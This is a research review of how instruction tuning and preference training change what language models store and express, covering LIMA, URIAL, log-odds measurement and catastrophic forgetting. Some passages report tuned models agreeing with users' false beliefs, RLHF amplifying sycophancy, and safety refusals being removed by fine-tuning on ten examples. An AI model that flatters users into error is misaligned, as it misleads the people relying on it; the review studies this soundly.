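# How instruction tuning affects stored knowledge and pragmatic reasoning in language models

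## Training stages, pragmatics and the meaning of lost knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and it writes by picking one piece after another. Developers build it in two broad steps. During pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous collection of text and learns many facts in the process. During post-training, developers adjust the network further so that it follows instructions and gives responses that people like. Instruction tuning is the first stage of post-training, though many writers use the term loosely for all of it. The network is called a base model before post-training and a tuned model afterwards.

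A tuned model sometimes fails a question that its base model got right. The model could have lost the fact, failed to retrieve it from the usual question, or retrieved it and then written something else. Tuning should also affect a model's grasp of pragmatics, the way context and speakers' intentions add to the literal meaning of words, because most tuning data is a form of conversation. It isn't obvious whether tuning improves or worsens that grasp.

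### From pretraining to preference training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. For each stretch of text it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax (exponentiate each score, divide by the total). Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to make the following quantity small. This is the standard form, as Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets it out:

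$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The loss is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. A network lowers its loss on "The capital of Australia is" by making "Canberra" probable, so it can learn facts even though the loss has no explicit term for them. "Stored knowledge" is shorthand for whatever in the weights makes "Canberra" probable. The training text is mostly web pages. For example, *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published corpus of three trillion tokens, came from the web archive Common Crawl. A base model trained only on such text continues documents. It may well respond to a question with a second question, because quizzes list questions one after another.

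Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses essentially the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the best-known early account, describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, including demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations for 16 passes. After one pass the model was already overfitting, with worsening predictions of unseen demonstrations, yet human ratings kept improving with more passes. The dataset is also tiny compared with pretraining corpora of trillions of tokens, which is one reason some researchers think tuning teaches little beyond format (the "superficial alignment hypothesis").

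Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts how strongly a rater would prefer one to the other. What "prefer" means depends on the instructions: as Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out, asking raters whether a response is true and asking which response they like are different requests, and the reward inherits the difference. Training then pursues this objective:

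$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the instruction-tuned one. The first term is the average reward $r(x,y)$ over prompts $x$ from the tuning set and the model's responses $y$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of the log of the ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

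Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what the two terms do to the model's output distribution. Reward alone makes it collapse. The best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response and none on anything else, and this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is a reweighted version of the starting model:

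$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt correct answer 80% of the time and a hedged one 20% of the time, and the reward for hedging is higher by 2. With $\beta = 1$ the odds of hedging rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the hedged answer ends up at 65%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 93%. The blunt answer never reaches zero. On paper, then, RLHF shifts emphasis among responses that the starting model could already give, and has no particular reason to destroy anything.

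A sceptic might caution against relying too heavily on this, because the formula describes an ideal end point for the model's outputs and does not describe its weights. The penalty also applies only to the prompts in the tuning set, so it does not directly discourage drift elsewhere. InstructGPT did get worse on some public language benchmarks, and OpenAI addressed this by adding a third term that rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text.

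Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation above for the reward, which turns out to be $\beta$ times the log ratio between the tuned and the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one compares two responses. That leaves a loss one can minimize directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, with no separate reward model:

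$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even while both become less probable.

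Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, usually get a further round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. Krishnamurthy describes this training with the same "reward minus drift" formula, though a small open-source implementation in the same review omits the drift penalty.

### Log probability and log odds

Much of the evidence on tuning consists of probabilities read directly from the model rather than text it generates. Because the probability of a phrase is a product of many small numbers, researchers add the logarithms of those numbers instead.

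Suppose a base model is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 and "Sydney" 0.15. The log probabilities are −0.51 and −1.90. Their difference, 1.39, is the log odds of Canberra against Sydney, equivalent to a ratio of four to one. Zero would mean no preference, and a negative number would mean a preference for Sydney. If the tuned version assigns 0.02 to Canberra and 0.005 to Sydney after the same words, because most of its probability has moved to chatty openings, the log probabilities drop to −3.91 and −5.30 but the log odds are still 1.39.

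Counting correct completions would show a drop from 60% to 2%, even though the model's preference between the two cities hasn't changed. Log odds can mislead in the opposite way, because they compare only the chosen pair and so miss that this tuned model says "Canberra" less often. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a comparison of 41 openly available models, uses log odds to score stories about characters with outdated beliefs. Asking a model in words which option is right is a different measurement and can give a different result.

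### Three things that "lost" can mean

In the same example, the model completed the sentence with "Canberra" before tuning. After tuning, when asked for the capital of Australia, it answers "Sydney" or writes an evasive paragraph.

In *erasure*, the information is no longer in the weights, so no prompt or small intervention will recover it. In *loss of access*, the weights still contain the information, but the usual question doesn't retrieve it. In *change of expression*, the model retrieves Canberra when asked for Australia's capital but gives a different answer or no definite one, perhaps because the user mentioned believing it was Sydney.

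| Test | Erasure | Loss of access | Change of expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Still fails, apart from lucky guesses | Some wordings bring Canberra back | Canberra returns once the wording removes the pressure, such as the user's stated opinion |
| Add worked examples with other countries | Right format, wrong city | Often recovers | Recovers if the examples show plain, direct answers |
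| Read the probability of "Canberra" | No better than for a model that never met the fact | Low after the usual question, high in other contexts | Often a close runner-up, and ahead once a plain answer has begun |
| Inspect internal states | Nothing to find | Readable in some contexts, faint or absent under the failing question | Readable under the failing question itself |
| Retrain briefly on *other* capitals | Canberra stays lost | Canberra returns without appearing in the training data | Canberra returns if the new data favours direct answers |

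One convincing recovery shows that a fact was not erased, but repeated failures don't show that it was, because a prompt nobody has tried might still work. A single correct answer could also be a guess, since a model that knows the names of Australian cities will sometimes say "Canberra", so experiments use hundreds or thousands of facts. If a test involves retraining, the retraining data has to leave out the facts being tested. Otherwise, the model might answer "Canberra" only because it was just taught to.

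Failures of access and failures of expression are hard to tell apart from a model's outputs, because rewording the prompt can fix both. The clear difference is in the model's internal states when it fails, but researchers disagree about how to interpret those states.

There is now good evidence that a language model can lose access to knowledge it still stores. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the term "spurious forgetting" for drops in performance that occur because the link between task and knowledge is disturbed, while the knowledge itself is intact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers cannot determine from accuracy at one point in training whether a fact has been erased or is hidden.

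The largest survey of the problem, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in more than half of its gradable attempts in at least one setting close to the original article, such as the article's own text cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it passes the same bar on each of four ordinary questions, two of which run in the reverse direction. Knowing is the stricter test, so some gap between the two is likely by construction, but the gap is large. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without a chain of thought they could not recall 25–33%. Across models, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly. All of these models had been through post-training, and the study has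 no base versions for comparison. It therefore shows that lost access is common in tuned models, but not whether tuning causes it, since pretraining alone might produce the same result.

Preference training is, in a sense, meant to change what a model expresses. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should be aware of but should not assert half the time. Preference training can also make a model's answers less truthful. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the small components that move information between positions in a text, in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Tuning left the heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged, but the ten strongest heads that carry a user's stated opinion had more than twice the effect in the tuned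 model (0.116 against 0.051 on average). Such a model could retrieve Canberra as the capital of Australia as well as before and still agree with a user who says it is Sydney.

### What a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave pragmatics its best-known theory. His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation contribute what its shared purpose requires at that point. Its more specific maxims are to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more, to try to say what is true, to be relevant, and to be clear. Hearers assume that speakers follow these maxims and use that assumption to infer what speakers mean but don't say.

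The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* retells his example of a driver who remarks on being low on gas and a passer-by who replies that there is a station around the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the station is open, but the reply would be pointless if it were closed. The driver assumes the passer-by is trying to help, and so concludes that the station is open, or at least that the passer-by thinks so. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. The speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, here by adding "but I don't know whether it is open", which distinguishes it from something the sentence strictly entails. Grice's account has rivals, and the encyclopedia's *Implicature* lists problems with it, including that speakers often have goals other than cooperation. For the most part, the experiments on language models use only the basic distinction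 between what someone said and what they meant.

There is a fair case that tuning helps here. The maxims resemble guidelines for raters, and InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to infer what the writer of a prompt intended, including what the prompt left implicit. A reward based on their rankings should favour responses to the intended meaning. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this. The study asked 22 models to explain why a speaker would choose one reply over another with nearly the same content. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters already scored around 6 out of 10, and models after DPO generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation by comparing it with a reference that GPT-4o had written and human annotators had approved. These scores correlated well with human ratings on a subset, but a tuned model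 may still gain some of its points by writing the way other tuned models do.

The case for harm starts with the fact that each episode of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ends after one prompt and one response. A clarifying question helps only in the next turn, so the model gets credit for asking one only if a rater happens to like the question itself. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had models write the expert's next line in real conversations about emotional support, teaching and persuasion. They then counted "grounding acts", which are clarifying questions, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgements. GPT-3.5's lines were on average 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one.

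Shaikh and colleagues also compared versions of the open model Mistral and concluded that SFT does not improve grounding and preference training erodes it. Their figures for emotional support are somewhat more mixed. From SFT to DPO, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of lines, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Agreement with humans about *where* the acts belong dropped for all three acts, though the margins of error overlapped. Preference training can also work directly against the maxim of saying no more than the exchange requires. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a bias towards verbosity and sycophancy among the things RLHF can amplify.

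These two lines of evidence don't really conflict. Yu and colleagues tested whether a model can explain an implied meaning when asked, while Shaikh and colleagues tested what it does unprompted. A model could understand that a request is ambiguous and proceed anyway, which would again be a change of expression, this time in pragmatics. Tuned models of 2026 do have this understanding in simple cases. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models, given no examples, filled the gaps in underspecified instructions as the context suggested in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases respectively. A test of tuned models alone can't show how much of that ability comes from tuning.

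### What else differs between a base model and a tuned one

The obvious remedy is to run both versions and compare. Unfortunately they differ in more than the training one wants to study.

Prompt format causes the most trouble when comparing base and tuned models. Tuned models expect a chat template, with special markers around each turn, and a base model may never have seen those markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) fed chat-formatted prompts to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and got gibberish. If that output were scored without accounting for the format, tuning would look like it had produced a huge gain in ability. Plain-text prompts can instead put the tuned model at a disadvantage. As Calderon and colleagues note, a tuned model asked to continue a document may do so in a reasonable way that never states the fact in question. *Language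 Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* deliberately used identical prompts for both kinds of model, then reran its 21 tuned models with each one's own template in case the plain format had lowered their scores.

Adding worked examples to the base model's prompt is the usual compromise, and it helps. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples, so part of the apparent benefit of tuning came from being shown the task. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how models and people describe abstract concepts, more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable under the original prompt. Two extra examples fixed that for some of the models. But examples also introduce bias. When they leaned towards one type of answer, the base models' answers shifted that way by 6 to 8 percentage points, about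 twice as far as the tuned models' did. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that even with examples in the base model's prompt, the tuned model has seen vastly more task-like data, so it examines how the two models' scores correlate instead of which is higher.

Undisclosed training also complicates comparisons between base and tuned models. Barolo sorts models into proprietary ones, whose makers publish what they choose; open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download but whose data stays private; and a few fully open ones, such as the OLMo 2 family, which include data and intermediate versions. Most base models available for comparison are open-weight. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on the output of other language models and so picked up tuned behaviour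 from it. Many developers also add a stage called midtraining between the two main steps, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that its data often includes text in instruction format. A comparison will understate the effect of tuning if the "base" model comes from after midtraining, because that model has already been trained on instructions. If the model comes from before midtraining, the comparison attributes the effects of both stages to tuning. Midtraining can be extensive, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports runs of hundreds of billions of tokens in recent coding models.

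Finally, a "tuned" model has usually gone through several stages of post-training. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate base models, adds that these stages differ between model families. Comparing a model only before and after tuning measures their combined effect, which can be misleading. Yu and colleagues were able to test OLMo 2 after each stage. In head-to-head judgements of the 32-billion-parameter version, the base model beat the SFT model, 56.7% to 43.2%, but the DPO model beat the base model, 85.8% to 14.2%. Comparing only the first and last versions would have suggested that tuning helps, without revealing that instruction tuning by itself seems to have made this model slightly worse.

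## LIMA and the claim that tuning teaches only format

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* and ran its best-known experiment. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue many kinds of text, including quizzes, forum quarrels and manuals. On this view, tuning selects one kind, the helpful reply, and adds hardly any content. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough.

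Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They used the ordinary supervised loss and no preference data. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the same helpful tone in all the responses.

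The researchers tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 230 they wrote themselves and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response next to another model's and chose the better one or declared a tie. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The 43% includes ties, so they preferred GPT-4 outright on 57% of the prompts. Still, GPT-4 was the strongest model of April 2023, and LIMA did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

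Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its replies, while filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data, which originally had none, raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%, although the researchers used ten test conversations and graded the replies themselves.

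### From "few examples" to "already known"

The argument is roughly that LIMA answers well and a thousand examples can't have contained everything its answers needed, so pretraining must have supplied the rest. The broader conclusion is that tuning in general mostly teaches format. These claims deserve quite different amounts of confidence.

How well LIMA answers depends on who is judging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models were no better than their base versions, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, and raters without expertise or much time missed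 the errors. LIMA's main evidence comes from the same kind of rater, so this result undermines that evidence. It still supports LIMA's hypothesis, because tuning changed the models' style and left their knowledge about the same.

The argument that a thousand examples are too few to hold the knowledge is convincing for facts, because most of what users ask about never appears in the tuning data. It is less obvious for skills, but *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for them too. The study froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a tiny adapter, which shifts each weight matrix along fixed random combinations of that matrix's strongest directions. Training sets only how far. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in total, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 76% to 91%.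 A method for solving word problems can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must have had most of it already.

The starting model, however, had already been through instruction tuning, and similar problems may have appeared in Qwen's pretraining data. The starting score is also uncertain, because Morris and colleagues list 88.2% for the same model before this training under another group's evaluation setup, which leaves a gain of under four points. Part of the reported gain is therefore probably answer format, though accuracy on the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems also rose, from 3.3% to 16%. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) included base models that had not been instruction tuned. In Qwen2.5 models, adapters of this kind kept most of the gain from full training. The team also found good settings without gradients, by repeatedly trying a few numbers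 and counting correct answers.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. LIMA shows that light tuning *can* produce a good assistant, but this doesn't imply that heavier tuning adds nothing more. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), for example, still defends the strong version of the claim. It describes supervised tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples as teaching a model to format reasoning it can already do, and concludes that pretraining limits what any post-training method can achieve.

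*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes judging whether a model already has an ability by what it can produce within a realistic amount of sampling and search, which the paper calls its accessible support. Some such limit is needed because softmax gives practically every string of tokens some probability, so a base model "can" trivially write any proof. Training that makes accessible behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that makes new ones accessible is creation. An answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts would count as accessible, while one that needs a long chain of individually unlikely steps might not. Supervised tuning can elicit abilities or create them, because demonstrations from a stronger model may contain behaviour that the student would practically never have produced. Finding out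 which has happened would require sampling the base model many times, since the number of training examples doesn't settle it. Li and Liu offer this as a diagnostic idea and concede that it has no unique measure.

### An assistant by prompt alone

If tuning only selects a format, a good prompt should be able to select it too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this on base models with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens. The prompt contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three example answers, which open by engaging with the question, list their points and end with a friendly summary. OpenAI models graded replies to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. Llama-2-70B also scored slightly higher than its tuned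 version (4.74 against 4.67), but the smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 against 4.47).

The same researchers compared base and tuned models token by token. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer questions, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. On average, the two models agreed on the top token at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three. The remaining tokens were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of the answer. The base model would also have chosen most of the factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs.

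The base model continues correctly once an answer is under way, which is good evidence that it has the facts. But it is easy to read too much into the percentages, because much of any text is predictable from the words just before it. A token count also gives the second half of a long word the same weight as a digit that determines whether a sum is correct.

The prompt's success was also narrower than it first appeared. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation benchmark scored out of 10. In all nine pairs of models, the tuned version had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL. URIAL scored higher on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. GPT-4's base model with URIAL scored 7.96 on the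 first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the GPT-4 released in March 2023 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

Some of this gap comes from the prompt rather than the base models. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A later Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples at all, against 7.00 with URIAL, when decoding always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition. Base models therefore follow instructions better than is often assumed, which gives the hypothesis some support. But adding examples stopped helping after 10 to 30, and a gap remained. It might reflect knowledge that tuning added, or only the limits of the prompts tried so far.

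### Style improves quickly, reasoning keeps improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced raters with benchmarks that have right answers. They tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of one task at a time: maths, coding, instruction following or questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples roughly as a power law. GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers in maths and two-fact questions by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full dataset.

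They also compared training on LIMA's data with training on task data. Llama-3-8B got 14.7% of GSM8K right after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to those same problems, using the prompt from the LIMA experiment, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained one 0.24% of the time. Preference scores can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy.

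The steady improvement may show the models learning to apply reasoning they already had rather than learning to reason, a possibility Raghavendra and colleagues leave open. All their tuning was supervised, which seems to be an inefficient way of eliciting an ability. When Morris and colleagues tuned 13 parameters, supervised tuning reached only 83% on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning reached 91%. They suggest that a demonstration doesn't mark which of its features matter, so the model has to learn all of them, while a reward identifies what matters. Slow improvement could therefore be due to the method as much as to the amount there is to learn.

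Raghavendra and colleagues also tested new knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They compared the base model with a version already tuned on two-fact questions. With the relevant event in the prompt, the tuned version answered 71 of 100 two-fact questions about the events, and the base model answered 34. Fine-tuning both models on the events instead gave scores of 55 and 37, but most of that lead existed before either model was given the events, when the scores were 27 and 12. Tuning can clearly add facts, as one would expect of any training on text that contains them.

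Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. A model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix to get a score for each token. They kept everything before that step as it was in the base model, and trained only a correction to the matrix so that the output probabilities matched the tuned model's. The correction can favour some words over others in a given state, but it can't change how the model combines information from earlier in the text. For Llama-2-7B the results were:

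| Version | Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | Answers both true and informative (TruthfulQA) | Toxicity score (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 |
| Base model with corrected last step | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 |
| Tuned model | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 |

The correction also eliminated unsafe responses to a set of harmful requests. It recovered 58% of tuning's gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness, averaged over this model and the 13-billion-parameter one.

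One worked example illustrates both halves of the result. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the base model adds the three prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the correction, it begins "To find the total cost", works through the items one by one, and correctly gets $204, $160 and $330. The new style has improved the reasoning, presumably because it leads the model to write out the steps. But the model then adds the three amounts incorrectly and gets $894. The tuned model gets the correct total, $694, and a token-by-token comparison shows that the two sums differ only in one digit.

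### Measuring what a model lacks in bits

By 2026 people were plainly using "superficial" in several senses: few examples, few parameters, a short prompt, a change to the last layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a single measure from algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Their *task* $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs, for example school maths problems with one point per correct answer. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$, for someone who already has a model with weights $\theta$, is

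$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and its length is in bits. Without the model the complexity is $C(T_\delta)$, and the difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task. The hypothesis then becomes a claim about numbers: for many useful tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, a short one is enough once you have the pretrained model.

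Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built Python scripts containing a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of a small adapter. They mostly used models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, which avoids the instruction data in midtraining. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, while no model they tested scored above 29.6% without help. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Following precise formatting instructions took larger programs, and the best scores required a little over a megabyte.

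In these terms, few examples, few parameters and a short prompt are all ways of writing a short program, so they are no longer rival arguments. Prompts give the shortest programs, small training sets do best at medium lengths, and adapters reach the highest scores. Raghavendra and colleagues' objection is also much weaker. They took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples *saturate* performance, but a task can need little information for a good score and much more for a nearly perfect one. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, and much larger programs barely improved on that.

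Chen and colleagues confine "superficial" to the last layer, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to do so. When they trained only that layer of Olmo 3 7B, the programs were long and the scores mediocre. Their objection seems right about the quantity of information. Chen and colleagues' result still bears on where in the network the change has to happen, a separate question that comparisons of internal states address more directly.

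Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to specify in their definition how short a program must be. They also can't estimate how long a program would have to be *without* a model, so they reasonably assume, but don't show, that these tasks are complex. Nor does a program's length measure how hard it is to find. A prompt of a few hundred bytes might elicit some ability yet be impractical for anyone to find, a difficulty that Li and Liu's budgets are meant to capture.

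The comparison across training stages is also less one-sided than the kilobyte figures suggest. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best GSM8K score any program achieved with the pretrained version was 58.4%. That program took 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's weights, which makes it closer to a replacement for the model than a change in format. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and using programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the shorter programs as a sign that post-training makes stored abilities easy to reach. However, they note that the post-training data for these models included the GSM8K training problems, which could explain part of the effect.

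### Tuning changes the weights that store knowledge

The psychologist Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that instruction tuning and RLHF update the same weights that encode knowledge and skills, and so produce a different model. This contradicts the picture of tuning as a thin layer on top of an untouched base model, which people often infer from the claim that tuning teaches only format. Filters that a company runs outside the model are separate and can be removed without retraining.

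The objection refutes both the picture and the inference that tuning is harmless or easy to undo, but not the hypothesis, which concerns how much tuning adds rather than where the changes are. Morris and colleagues' adapter alters weight matrices throughout the network, yet everything it learns fits into 26 bytes. A small change can still do harm, as a very short instruction to deny knowing any geography would.

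Lin's own example fits this middle position. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with open weights, refuses many political questions or answers them with the party line, partly because of its weights and partly because of filters in the official app. Outside groups have changed the weights so that it answers, while largely keeping its other abilities. Some trained it on factual answers to the suppressed questions, so it is unclear whether the original weights already stored those answers. Others removed the parameters most associated with censorship, which is better evidence that the answers were still stored.

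The hypothesis also does not address the loss of knowledge during tuning. Lin and colleagues, though sympathetic to it, report that the base model Mistral-7B, given their prompt, correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name to Meta, while the tuned version answered that it had not. They also cite a case in which supervised tuning lowered a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 42.5 to 30.3. They describe both as forgetting, but either could be a loss of access to knowledge the model still stores, and some facts that disappear during fine-tuning later come back.

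## Old facts that disappear and return during fine-tuning

Neural networks trained on new material often get worse at old material. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually measure it as a drop in test scores. Since 2024, several groups have argued that much of the drop in language models occurs because the model has lost access to abilities it still has. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that fine-tuning biases a model towards its newest abilities and leaves the older ones in place, so a different prompt can bring an older ability back.

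To test for spurious forgetting, Zheng and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took two versions of the model, one from step 150 and one from the end of the stage, retrained each for a single pass on half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for the version from step 150 and 96% for the version from the end of the stage.

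Safety behavior can also disappear and return during fine-tuning. After training on ten examples that cast it as an obedient agent, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from resisting 100% of harmful requests to resisting none. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of retention than the return of old facts, because ten refusals may be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

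### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Zheng and colleagues had to show the model some of the people from earlier training again to recover the old facts, but Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts come back without any reminder. Palit and colleagues also used biographies of fictitious people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A have answers only from the first half, and the 2,000 people in set B only from the second.

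They trained a small transformer on A and B together until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on facts about 500 new people without showing it A or B again. In one version of the experiment, the new people (set C) had answers from both halves. In the other (set B′), all their answers came from the second half, like those of B. The tests used wordings that the model had not seen in training.

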